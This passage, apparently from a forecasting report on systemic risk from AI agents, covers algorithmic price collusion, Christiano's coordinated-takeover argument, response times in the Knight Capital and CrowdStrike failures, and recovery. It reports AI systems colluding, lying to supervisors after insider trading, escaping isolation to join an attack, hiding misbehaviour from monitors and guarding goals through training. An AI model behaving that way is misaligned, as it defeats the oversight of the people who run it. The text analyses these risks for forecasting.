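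For example, suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. A seller who undercuts the other earns $15 for one day. If the rival then cuts its own price so far that both earn $4 a day for two days, the first seller has gained $5 and lost $12, leaving it $7 worse off. Neither seller needs an agreement, or even a belief about the other, if each has learned to cut its price after the other does and then raise it again. A programmer could write the same rule by hand, but here nobody did, so reading the firms' instructions wouldn't reveal it.

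*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives a more demanding test of how reliably this happens. Two identical firms with constant costs sell competing products, and a fixed formula turns their prices into sales. In each period, each firm's program can choose any number as its price, rather than picking from a short list. It receives only the market prices and its own profits. One part of the program chooses prices, and another, trained alongside it, estimates how profitable those choices will be. The training also rewards some variety, so the program keeps experimenting.

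The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, which is 137 years if prices change daily but about five weeks if they change every minute. Frick also checked whether a program could gain by cutting its price for a single period. In 36% of the simulations it could not, because the other program's response cost it more than it had gained. In the rest, the price cut was profitable, so stable collusion was not the usual result even in a very simple market.

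*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, questions whether the punishments are really punishments, suggesting that a program that undercuts its rival may only be maximising immediate profit. It also notes that learned strategies earned less when the simulations allowed finer steps between prices. Frick's programs could choose any price, which partly answers the second objection. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) addresses the first with tests that pushed a rival's price up and down. The program cut its price after cuts and generally raised it after rises, as a collusive strategy requires. Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the difference matters more to a forecaster, because a program that only maximises immediate profit has no incentive to hold back in a crisis to preserve later cooperation.

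Anand and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Fish and colleagues, in which pricing agents built on language models learned to collude in a repeated game. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers' agents colluded more when they could message one another. Some models were more likely to collude than others, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed how the agents behaved.

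The simulated traders of Dou, Goldstein and Ji cooperated through threats or shared learning errors. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, they reacted too little to the information they had, which made prices less informative and trading harder for everyone else.

All of this evidence comes from long periods of repetition under stable rules, and a crisis is neither long nor stable. A forecaster can learn little from it about whether agents would all sell at once. It is indirectly relevant because tacit cooperation could leave a market with fewer willing buyers when a shock arrives, and because agents may not act independently even if the channels between them are cut.

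### The argument about influence-seeking systems

Christiano's scenario needs stronger coordination, in which systems that have behaved well for years stop doing so at about the same time. *What failure looks like* starts from training, in which developers try out a vast number of ways of behaving and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because a good score gets it released and trusted with more work. Developers cannot tell it apart from a system that simply does its job by looking at the score alone.

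Christiano argues that one reason to expect many such systems is that influence would be useful for a great many goals, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. A reason to expect few is that training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to pretend successfully. Christiano replies that training will eventually produce systems that are capable enough, and that a slight increase in influence-seeking may then improve their score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal.

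Correcting bad behaviour does not show what a system has learned. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) gives the example of a system that disables a server and receives a low score for it. The system might learn to leave servers alone, or it might learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people are likely to notice and punish. Both lessons fit the training equally well, and Christiano does not know which one a system would learn. Repeatedly penalising small offences could therefore produce systems that commit none until they can commit a large one.

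The behaviour changes because the incentives change. As long as people and other AI systems can correct a failure, a system that seizes control of its own small domain will lose it again and face retraining. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system and a failed one is worth −9. On average, the system gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 90%. No single system could expect those odds, but a large group acting together might. According to Christiano, joining in is reasonable only if the others will join too, much as in a human revolt or coup.

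The structure is the same as the fund's. In one stable state, every system cooperates because it expects the others to stop any that do not, and in another, none of them expects resistance. A war could move the systems from the first state to the second, because it makes problems harder to detect and gives cover to odd behaviour. The move could also happen in steps, with a few systems misbehaving, which makes human control look weaker and persuades more systems to follow. The more easily AI systems could overpower people, the fewer misbehaving systems it takes to start the process.

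The fund experiment gives some reason to doubt that the systems would all switch together. Thirty copies of one model, given the same facts, disagreed about what the others would do. Mistakes would also have worse consequences in a revolt than in the fund, where an investor who leaves needlessly gives up only a modest gain. Systems that revolted at the wrong time would expose themselves and alert everyone to the danger. However, the copies in the experiment could not communicate and had only one attempt, and a small change in their information was enough to align their beliefs.

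Some of what the argument requires, including rule-breaking, concealment and unplanned joint action, has already happened in some form. Danielsson and Uthemann recount an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. When it received private information, the model traded on it illegally and then lied to its supervisors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although the company had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

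The rest is still conjecture. No observation described here shows that ordinary training produces systems with a lasting aim of gaining influence. None shows such a system behaving well because people could still correct it, or recognising when they no longer could. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task may look the same from outside as one that seeks power, but the two would behave very differently in a crisis that offered no reward for the task. In the 2023 talk, Christiano called the conclusions somewhat speculative, with chances in the tens of percent. Christiano also thought that if every system trained by deep learning had turned against people then, people would probably have coped. That judgement is nearly four years old, and AI now does far more of the world's work.

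### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about hiring others to act on one's behalf. Such agents can earn extra income, known as agency rents, when the employer cannot see everything they know and do. Economists' models usually assume that these agents are perfectly rational, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has to show why.

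Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, put this objection to Christiano. He answered that the scenario does not need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, build up influence, and use it later, possibly in a conflict with people. The economic models cover how much an agent can extract from its employer, but not what it does with the proceeds. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent, so the literature has hardly examined the case in dispute. Most of its models also assume that someone can enforce the contract.

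Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too* discusses the example of a young monarch. Advisers have sometimes deposed their rulers, but economists rarely if ever list this among agency failures. The useful comparison, which emerged in the discussion of Armstrong's reply, is between how often child rulers and adult rulers lost their thrones.

Hanson's objection still undermines any argument that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous. Carlier and Davidson accept that the size of the rents matters, because systems that compete away nearly all their earnings would have little influence to use later. But Hanson's own list of things that make agency harder includes agents that can easily coordinate, and Christiano's scenario depends on that condition.

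In the discussion of Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a different objection. He argues that the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another and make society more stable. Ngo compares the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. Society might not recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely.

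Wei Dai, another participant, replied that joint failures of this kind have happened without strong coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders took power for themselves. Dai thinks today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little that they do not already have. AI systems might think they had more to gain if they expected people to take back their influence later, or expected to seize a great deal during the disorder.

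Ngo answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. If each is about as powerful as a company is now, a group of them would find it hard to cause a catastrophe if the rest opposed them, but it would be fairly easy if each is as powerful as a country. A forecaster can look for evidence of this, such as how many separate systems would have to act together to disable a country's payments or power supply, and whether the systems that monitor them run on the same model.

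Evidence about the systems' intentions will be harder to interpret. Christiano expected that if the problem was real, researchers would probably be able to demonstrate it in a laboratory before it caused a disaster. A convincing demonstration would have to show a system that, without being trained to, behaves well under strong oversight and badly once it has reason to think the oversight has failed. Failure to find one is weaker evidence, because if the argument is right, a system will behave well in any test it recognises. This makes the argument difficult to refute, so forecasters should decide beforehand which test results would lower their estimate, and by how much.

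## Checking whether there is time to intervene

People can stop a group of misbehaving agents without knowing whether the agents are confused, copying one another or seeking influence, as long as they act soon enough. A forecaster can't judge whether people will act in time from the agents' speed alone. A fault that spreads over an hour does little damage if someone can stop it in a minute, but even one that takes a month to spread can be disastrous if nobody looks for a year.

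The useful comparison is between two times. The spreading time is how long the harm takes to reach a level that matters. The intervention time is how long people take to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. If the loss builds up steadily, then

loss before the stop = rate of loss × intervention time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the trading firm, describes in unusual detail how staff responded to the firm's failure on 1 August 2012, although that failure was not a cascade.

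In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally stopped sending orders once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted them and never retested the rest. The signal that switched on the new code also switched on the old code.

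When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran the old code, which kept sending orders with no count to stop it. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The firm unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

At that rate, halving the 45 minutes would have saved about $230 million. Halving only the time to notice would have saved less. If noticing had taken 20 of the 45 minutes, for example, noticing in ten would have saved about $100 million.

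Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. They therefore spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong while the system kept trading. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

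Knight also had two chances to avoid the delay. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails naming the old code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account also had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At its average pace, the unwanted trading would have passed the limit in about a second.

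### Why the rate is seldom constant

The $10 million a minute is an average. During the incident, Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. The signal then switched on the old code on those servers too.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that the repair came after 20 minutes and that each server then lost money as fast as the first. Knight would have been losing about $2 million a minute before the repair and $17 million a minute after it. Disconnecting everything just before the repair would have limited the loss to about $42 million. (These timings are invented, and part of the real loss may have come later, when Knight got rid of the shares.)

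In a cascade, the rate also depends on the feedback strength, g. If each round of responses takes five minutes, a team that stops the cascade after 20 minutes instead of 40 allows four rounds instead of eight:

| Feedback strength | What happens to the loss in each round | Share of the loss avoided by stopping at 20 minutes instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | Halves | 6% |
| g = 1 | Stays the same | 50% |
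| g = 2 | Doubles | 94% |

A faster response helps most when harm keeps causing more harm. When the harm is dying out, most of it has happened before anyone can act, so a quick response team adds little.

Knight's staff could read every line of their software and still misdiagnosed the fault under pressure. People who insist on an explanation before they act could wait much longer with a learned agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding and intervening, and points out that an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning before anyone understands the cause. A forecaster should ask whether an organisation's staff are allowed to intervene before they have a diagnosis, since diagnosis took most of Knight's 45 minutes.

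### Slow agents in a large group

Learned agents that run on language models are probably too slow to crash a market within a second. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, the fastest trading hardware responds to market data in 13.9 nanoseconds. In a simulated trading test, a fairly small language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, at least 50 million times as long. *Agentic Trading* (2026) also rules out language models for high-frequency trading, where fixed rules or very small neural networks make the decisions. An agent could still choose the settings for a rule-based trading program, and a crash within seconds would then come from that program running on the agent's settings.

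Systems that combine several language models are slower still. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* timed a popular open-source system in which models act as analysts, researchers, managers and a trader. The system took more than 240 seconds per decision, even in its fastest configuration.

However, a crash can be fast even when each agent is slow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* showed three language models a fake headline about an accounting investigation. Two sold in every case and the third in 77%, nearly always selling the whole position. The researchers then simulated a market in which each agent held 300 shares, decided once every 240 seconds and sold as often as the real models had. With agents based on one of the models, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

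The agents' clocks were staggered, so with 400 agents, one of them made a decision every 0.6 seconds on average. If all of them sold, 120,000 shares would reach the market within four minutes. A single program selling the same number over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. When agents share a trigger, the spreading time therefore depends on how long the whole group takes to respond. Adding agents increases the number of shares sold without lengthening that time.

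Four minutes is a long time for a trading program, but it gives a person very little time to intervene. A fall that slow also failed to trigger the simulation's circuit breaker in any of the runs with a fake headline. The breaker was modelled on the one US exchanges use for large shares, which pauses trading if the price stays 5% away from its recent average for 15 seconds. One likely reason it failed is that the average followed the price down. A different safeguard, which froze new orders after an unusually large fall within one minute, prevented the crashes.

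The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, so its agent counts do not apply to a whole stock exchange. The timing is more useful, because an agent that takes four minutes to decide may also take four minutes to notice that it should stop. None of the 15 academic designs reviewed in the paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model.

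### Agents faster than depositors

Agents look fast compared with the people and routines they replace. Kohli's savings agents checked every day, while the traditional adviser reviewed each client once a month. Bank deposits may be a more serious case, because banks and their regulators base their emergency plans on how fast customers move money.

In a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) warned that agents could speed up withdrawals when banks are under stress. Customers once had to make each transfer themselves. Barr said that agents could detect better interest rates or signs of trouble and move the money on their own, contributing to "runs that unfold in minutes" (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Banks and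 regulators might not be able to respond in that time.

The same comparison applies to a bank. Suppose it has $2 billion in cash and needs three hours to borrow more. If customers withdraw $200 million an hour, the cash lasts ten hours and the bank survives. If agents withdraw ten times as fast, the cash lasts one hour and runs out before the bank can borrow more. This can happen even if nobody panics more and the agents are right about the bank.

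Regulators may also be slow to notice. In early 2025, the Fed's Barr said that supervisors needed real-time deposit data and enough history to tell whether a movement was unusual (American Banker, *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*). Deciding how to respond may take longer too. Major banks told the Fed that they had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts and could not verify that the customers had agreed. Such a bank must either risk blocking its own customers or risk letting a thief empty their accounts.

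Barr was warning about a hypothetical run and said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Crosman (2026) reports in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make an agent-driven run unlikely any time soon.

The technical hurdles are a good reason for a low estimate now. Customer inertia is a weaker reason in the longer term, because it protects banks only until customers appoint an agent. After that, the agent can move the money while the customer does nothing. Forecasters can track how much deposit money agents may move without asking, and whether banks delay or limit large transfers, which would lengthen the spreading time again.

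### Harm that sets off no alarm

The famous cascades are a biased sample. A crash has a clear date and victim, so it gets an official inquiry with a timeline measured in seconds. Harm that builds up over months may get no inquiry or timeline, so a forecaster who collects well-known cases will mostly collect fast ones.

Suppose a company's agents decide 50,000 refund requests a day and wrongly approve one in every 1,000, at a cost of $100 each. The company loses $5,000 a day, too little to trigger any limit on losses. An employee checks 200 decisions a day and so sees a wrong approval about every five days, but recognises only one in ten of them because they look like ordinary refunds. On average, the employee takes about 50 days to discover the first one, and by then the company has lost $250,000. If agents at 2,000 companies share the fault, the losses over those 50 days total $500 million,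 more than Knight lost.

The employee may also dismiss the first discovery as a single mistake. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), human supervision breaks down even when an organisation has full access to its agents, because the agents produce so much activity that supervisors tire or begin to trust them automatically, and because the reasoning behind an outcome is scattered over many handoffs between agents. More checking would help, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can be expensive and can remove the main benefit of agents, which is that they work on their own.

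The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows that warning signs can last for weeks without leading to a decision. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) reports that an internal team had noticed the agents' improvised message board and their forbidden internet access by 26 May. The agents began breaking into the other company's systems on 10 July, about 45 days later. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the break-in the next day. OpenAI had far more time to intervene than Knight's staff did. Its staff had responded to some of the earlier problems, but testing resumed before anyone had put the signs together.

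Knight had a slow failure of its own. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders. People in Christiano's scenario deal with small failures in much the same way.

The old code on Knight's eighth server did not conceal its activity, so the time to notice it depended only on Knight's monitoring. Staying below any limit it had information about would help an influence-seeking learned agent avoid detection, so its slowness could be a result of the monitoring.

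### What to measure instead of speed

Raftari proposes comparing the shortest time in which an agent could cause harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop it. For a forecast about many agents, that means finding out:

- how soon the whole group, not one agent, could cause a loss that the organisation cannot absorb
- how long past faults ran before someone recognised them, including those that came to light only in a later review
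- who may disconnect the agents, and whether that person has to explain the fault first
- how long a stop takes to work, including the time for orders or payments already on their way
- whether the loss grows from one round to the next, and whether a likely repair could make it grow faster

Organisations can measure several of these in drills, by introducing a harmless fault without warning and timing the response. The share of drills in which people act in time is a better input for a forecast than the average response time. If five drills take 4, 6, 7, 8 and 50 minutes, and the harm takes 20 minutes, people would be too late in one drill out of five, even though the average is 15 minutes. Five drills are too few to estimate the share well, and the share in real incidents will probably be lower, because a war or a major cyberattack would give the same staff several emergencies at once.

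Some organisations can avoid a race to stop harm before it spreads. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a process in which nothing an AI agent writes is used until it passes review. A slow review then delays the work but does not let harm spread. The paper also notes that some problems will appear only afterwards, and a bank cannot hold every payment for inspection. If an organisation relies on an automatic stop instead, the forecaster should ask for a test showing that it triggers on slow falls as well as sudden ones.

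## Checking whether stopping the agents restores the system

Stopping a system in time limits the damage, but it doesn't restore service to customers. In 1987, portfolio insurers resumed selling when the futures halt ended, because the halt had not changed their formulas.

Recovery takes four steps, which accounts of past failures often merge:

1. **Halting the activity.** The systems stop doing harm.
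2. **Undoing the effects.** People reverse what the systems have already done.
3. **Repairing the cause.** People change the systems so that the same conditions will not produce the same failure.
4. **Resuming the service.** Customers get back what the systems used to provide.

Fixed rules made each step easier. A program stops when someone disconnects it and does nothing beforehand to prepare for it. The exchanges could cancel some trades from the 2010 flash crash because they had a record of every trade and could identify those made at absurd prices. Engineers could repair a program by finding and fixing the faulty line, although Knight's staff removed the wrong code and made the problem worse. Many programs did one narrow job that their owners could do without for a while. For example, clients who suspended portfolio insurance in 1987 lost some protection but kept their shares.

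### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches its customers' computers for attacks, and it changes the software's detection settings 10 to 12 times a day. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty change at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that connected after that were safe, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the change affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery and some emergency call centres stopped working.

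According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash happened because the settings could refer to 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since February because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new settings required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input, read memory it should not have, and crashed the whole computer.

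Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that did not yet have it. A crashed computer cannot download a correction, and the bad file was still on its disk when it restarted. CrowdStrike's software also loads early in start-up, so the computer could crash again before anyone could use it. Some computers downloaded the corrected file during a restart, occasionally after several attempts.

On the others, someone had to remove the file. Microsoft released a repair tool that a technician ran from a USB drive, one computer at a time. The technician often needed the computer's encryption recovery key or an administrator's account. Stanford UIT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users to allow up to 20 minutes for a guided repair. At 20 minutes each, 50 technicians working ten hours a day would need about a week to repair 10,000 computers.

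Three accounts disagree about how many computers needed manual repair, and none gives a count. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* described manual repair of every affected device. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024), written four days after the failure, reported that most customers could recover by restarting. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a hearing, a CrowdStrike executive testified that most of the recovery came after the company introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By any of these accounts, recovery took far longer than the 78 minutes needed to withdraw the file.

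| Step | What happened | Time after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | CrowdStrike withdrew the file | 78 minutes |
| Undo | Customers restarted or repaired their computers, and about 99% of the usual number were online by 29 July | 10 days |
| Resume | Most airlines recovered after the weekend, but Delta was still cancelling hundreds of flights on 22 July | 3 days or more |
| Repair | CrowdStrike wrote the main fix on 25 July and planned the last safeguard for 19 August | 6 to 31 days |

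Delta's case shows that one company can take longer than another to resume service after the same fault. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and accounted for about two-thirds of the world's cancellations on 22 July.

Most customers were running again before CrowdStrike finished fixing the cause. This was reasonably safe because the engineers knew exactly which settings caused the crash and could block them while they finished the repair.

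The number of computers to repair depended on how CrowdStrike had decided, long before the failure, to release updates. It released new versions of its software in stages but sent new settings to all customers at once, because it did not regard settings as code. If it had sent the file to 1% of customers first and noticed the crashes, technicians might have had about 85,000 computers to repair. CrowdStrike now releases settings in stages too, so customers who get them later also wait longer for protection against new attacks.

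### Circuit breakers and the rush to get ahead of them

CrowdStrike's software could not anticipate the withdrawal of a file. People do anticipate a halt in trading, and learned agents might.

US exchanges pause share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause it again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the system halted trading once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days that March. The pause gives investors time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

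But a published limit also gives them a reason to sell before the market reaches it. Suppose the price is $94 and trading will stop at $93. An investor expects the price to reopen at $90 if there is a halt and to recover to $97 if there is not. If q is the chance of a halt, selling now is better than waiting when

94 > 90q + 97(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Each sale moves the price closer to $93 and raises q for everyone else, so this is another case of strategic complementarity.

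Economists call this pull towards the limit the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect arises because investors do not want to hold shares they will be unable to sell during a halt. In E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile, trading increased and sharp drops became more likely as the market approached a limit, as the model predicted. However, markets tend to become more volatile in any large fall, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same fall with and without a circuit breaker, which is possible only in the model.

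By contrast, research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts of March 2020. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and returns became more stable on average. Four halts in one month are a small sample, and exchanges have an interest in showing that their safeguards work. The two studies also measured different things, and overall volatility can rise even while traders avoid aggressive orders just before a halt.

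The design of the breaker probably matters. China introduced one in January 2016 with a limit of only 5%. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price would reduce these side effects.

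Even an unexpected trading halt does not remove the cause of a fall in prices. The pandemic was still under way when trading resumed after the halts of March 2020. According to *2020 Hindsight*, prices rose slightly after the first three of those halts and then ended the day even lower.

It is uncertain whether learned agents would rush to sell before a halt. They are capable of it, because a language model can read the exchange's rules, and the models in Anand and colleagues' fund experiment reasoned about when others would leave. But those models disagreed about what the others would do, which could spread out their sales. In the Federal Reserve experiment, most models ignored other traders until an added instruction explained when following them was profitable. A similar instruction about halts might have a similar effect.

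*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* simulated a market with a circuit breaker, but its agents sold at rates measured beforehand and could not react to an approaching halt. It therefore does not show whether learned agents would react to one. Agents that learn by trial and error would have few real halts to learn from, since US exchanges halted trading only five times between 1988 and March 2020, but they could practise in simulations.

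Breeden said the Bank of England was working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of agents cause herding. A tester could extend this work by running the same agents through the same market fall, with and without a circuit breaker that the agents know about, and comparing when they sell.

### Undoing what agents have done

CrowdStrike's file crashed every affected computer for the same reason, so the same fix worked on all of them. Agents with a shared flaw may each do something different. One might sell a client's shares, another might cancel an insurance policy, and a third might send customers the wrong advice. Someone has to find the harmful actions before reversing them. If 1,000 agents each took 50 actions during the failure and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each action, the review takes 2,500 hours, even if only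 a few were harmful.

Reversing an agent's actions may also need other people's consent. In 2010 the exchanges could cancel trades for both the buyer and the seller. Nobody has comparable authority over an agent's payment to a foreign supplier, or over a rival's decision to cut prices in response to the agent's offer. A forecaster can ask what share of an agent's actions the organisation could reverse on its own, and how long it would have to do so.

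Agents may also leave notes, messages and code that other agents will read. If staff replace the agents but keep their shared files, the new agents could pick up the same behaviour, much as the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating. Deleting the files would prevent this, but would also remove records the investigation needs.

### Rollback and retraining

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version that people believe worked. After the CrowdStrike failure, customers who rented virtual computers from Microsoft could try restoring a backup from before 19 July. A developer can restore an earlier AI model in much the same way, because the model is a stored set of numbers.

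A rollback repairs the cause only if the earlier version lacks the flaw. Restoring the previous model removes a harmful habit that came from last week's fine-tuning, but not one that came from the original training, because every version has it. In that case, the failure appeared only now because conditions changed. CrowdStrike's software had this second type of flaw. An input had been missing for 142 days, and the fault went undetected through a stress test and four earlier releases of settings. Returning to the previous settings stopped the crashes but left the fault in place. The engineers found it because they could compare the 21 inputs expected with the 20 supplied.

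With a learned agent, a developer may have only test results to go on. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the flaw arrived with the latest update. The previous version then passes every test. If the tests would catch the flaw 90% of the time, the chance that the restored version is clean rises to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%.

If the flaw appears mainly in a crisis and the tests would catch it only 10% of the time, passing them raises the chance only from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 63%, which gives the developer almost no new information. A flaw with a rare trigger, like the German habit in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, could easily go undetected.

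Another option is to switch to a different supplier's model, but models from different companies share many mistakes. Waiting for a new model may not help either. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later ones. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement, but it is a reason to check any replacement model for the old flaw.

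Retraining can work when developers know what to remove, as when OpenAI reversed emergent misalignment. When they can't find the disposition behind a failure, they can only penalise the behaviour they have seen, and the system may learn only to hide that behaviour, as in Christiano's example of the disabled server.

Tests of the retrained system may not reveal this. OpenAI found that one of its models reasoned so elaborately about how tasks were scored that researchers sometimes struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested or trained. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, describes a language model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models, apparently to protect goals it believes its developers share. A system that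 reasoned this way about a harmful goal might behave well throughout retraining and keep the goal.

An organisation that cannot repair an agent can still restrict it, for example by withdrawing its access to payments or limiting the size of its orders. Kohli's cap on agents' share of trading sets such a limit for a whole market. CrowdStrike's engineers did something similar when they blocked the dangerous settings, but they knew which settings to block. An organisation with a misbehaving agent may have to guess, and may then block too little or lose much of the service.

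### Resuming without the agents

During the CrowdStrike failure, customers could have avoided further crashes by removing the software. Stanford told its users not to remove it, because attackers were already looking for unprotected computers. Stopping agents that run a service people depend on creates the same difficulty, but the people who used to do the work may also have left.

Suppose a company receives 50,000 insurance claims a day and its agents handle them all. The 25 remaining staff can handle 100 each, or 2,500 in total. If the company switches the agents off for ten days, 475,000 claims pile up. If the repaired agents can handle 60,000 a day, they need another 47 or 48 days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new claims. A two-day halt would leave 95,000 claims, which would take nine or ten days to clear.

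This gives managers a reason to delay a halt, or to restart the agents before anyone has found the cause. It also makes Christiano's point of no recovery somewhat more concrete. Society would be close to that point if switching off a large group of agents did more harm than leaving them on, and nobody could repair them while they ran.

An organisation can measure how much of a service would survive without its agents by switching them off for a day and counting how much work people finish. The result will probably be too high, because staff can postpone difficult cases for a day but not for a month. A forecaster should also ask when the organisation last ran this test, since people lose skills they do not use.

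### The Bank of England's proposals

Breeden's June 2026 speech raised several possible remedies, mostly as questions for central banks. They would help with different steps.

Breeden asked whether markets need circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would help halt trading but not restore the market. They could also remove buyers, if agents do much of the buying by then. The five-second pause in 2010 worked partly because buyers came back, and agents disabled by a kill switch could not come back.

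The other proposals concerned cyberattacks and faulty software updates, but they are relevant to agents too. One was a system that would let one bank take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022. This is probably the most useful proposal for resuming service, because customers could make payments before the first bank recovered. It would work less well if both banks' agents ran on the same model. Breeden also wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely, and the second bank may then need help itself.

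Another proposal was to require key firms to have completely separate backup systems. These would also help firms resume service, provided the backup uses a different AI model from the main system. A backup in a different building with its own power supply would still fail along with the main system if both used the same model and it misread the same information.

Breeden also asked whether firms should be able to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. This would help undo hidden changes made by an intruder or an agent. It would not repair a flaw in the model, because the firm would reinstall the same flawed model.

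The need for such measures may grow even if agents never cause a market crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI is finding software vulnerabilities faster, so firms will have to patch more often, which creates more chances of disruption if they manage the changes badly. A firm that rushes out a security update has less time to release it in stages, the precaution CrowdStrike lacked.

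Breeden doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. Approval would prevent some harm and leave less to undo, but reviewing 50,000 decisions a day at one minute each would take more than 100 full-time staff. A firm could instead require approval only for actions it cannot reverse, such as large payments to other banks. For the rest, it could accept stopping the agents later, as long as it has tested that it can find and undo what they did before then.

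## Turning the comparison into a forecast

After testing how agents respond to a false report and how long staff take to stop them, a forecaster still has to turn the results into a probability. Forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened, then adjust for what is different this time.

### Choosing the past cases

The similar events form a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Suppose the class is stock market cascades since 1987. The crashes of 1987 and 2010 make two in about 40 years, or 0.05 a year. Adding the failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike doubles the rate to 0.1, although neither was a cascade. Counting only cascades since 2000 gives one in 27 years, or 0.04 a year. A class of cascades from which society never recovered is empty, so its base rate is zero. Someone could defend any of these classes, and a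 forecaster who reports only one has largely determined the estimate by choosing it.

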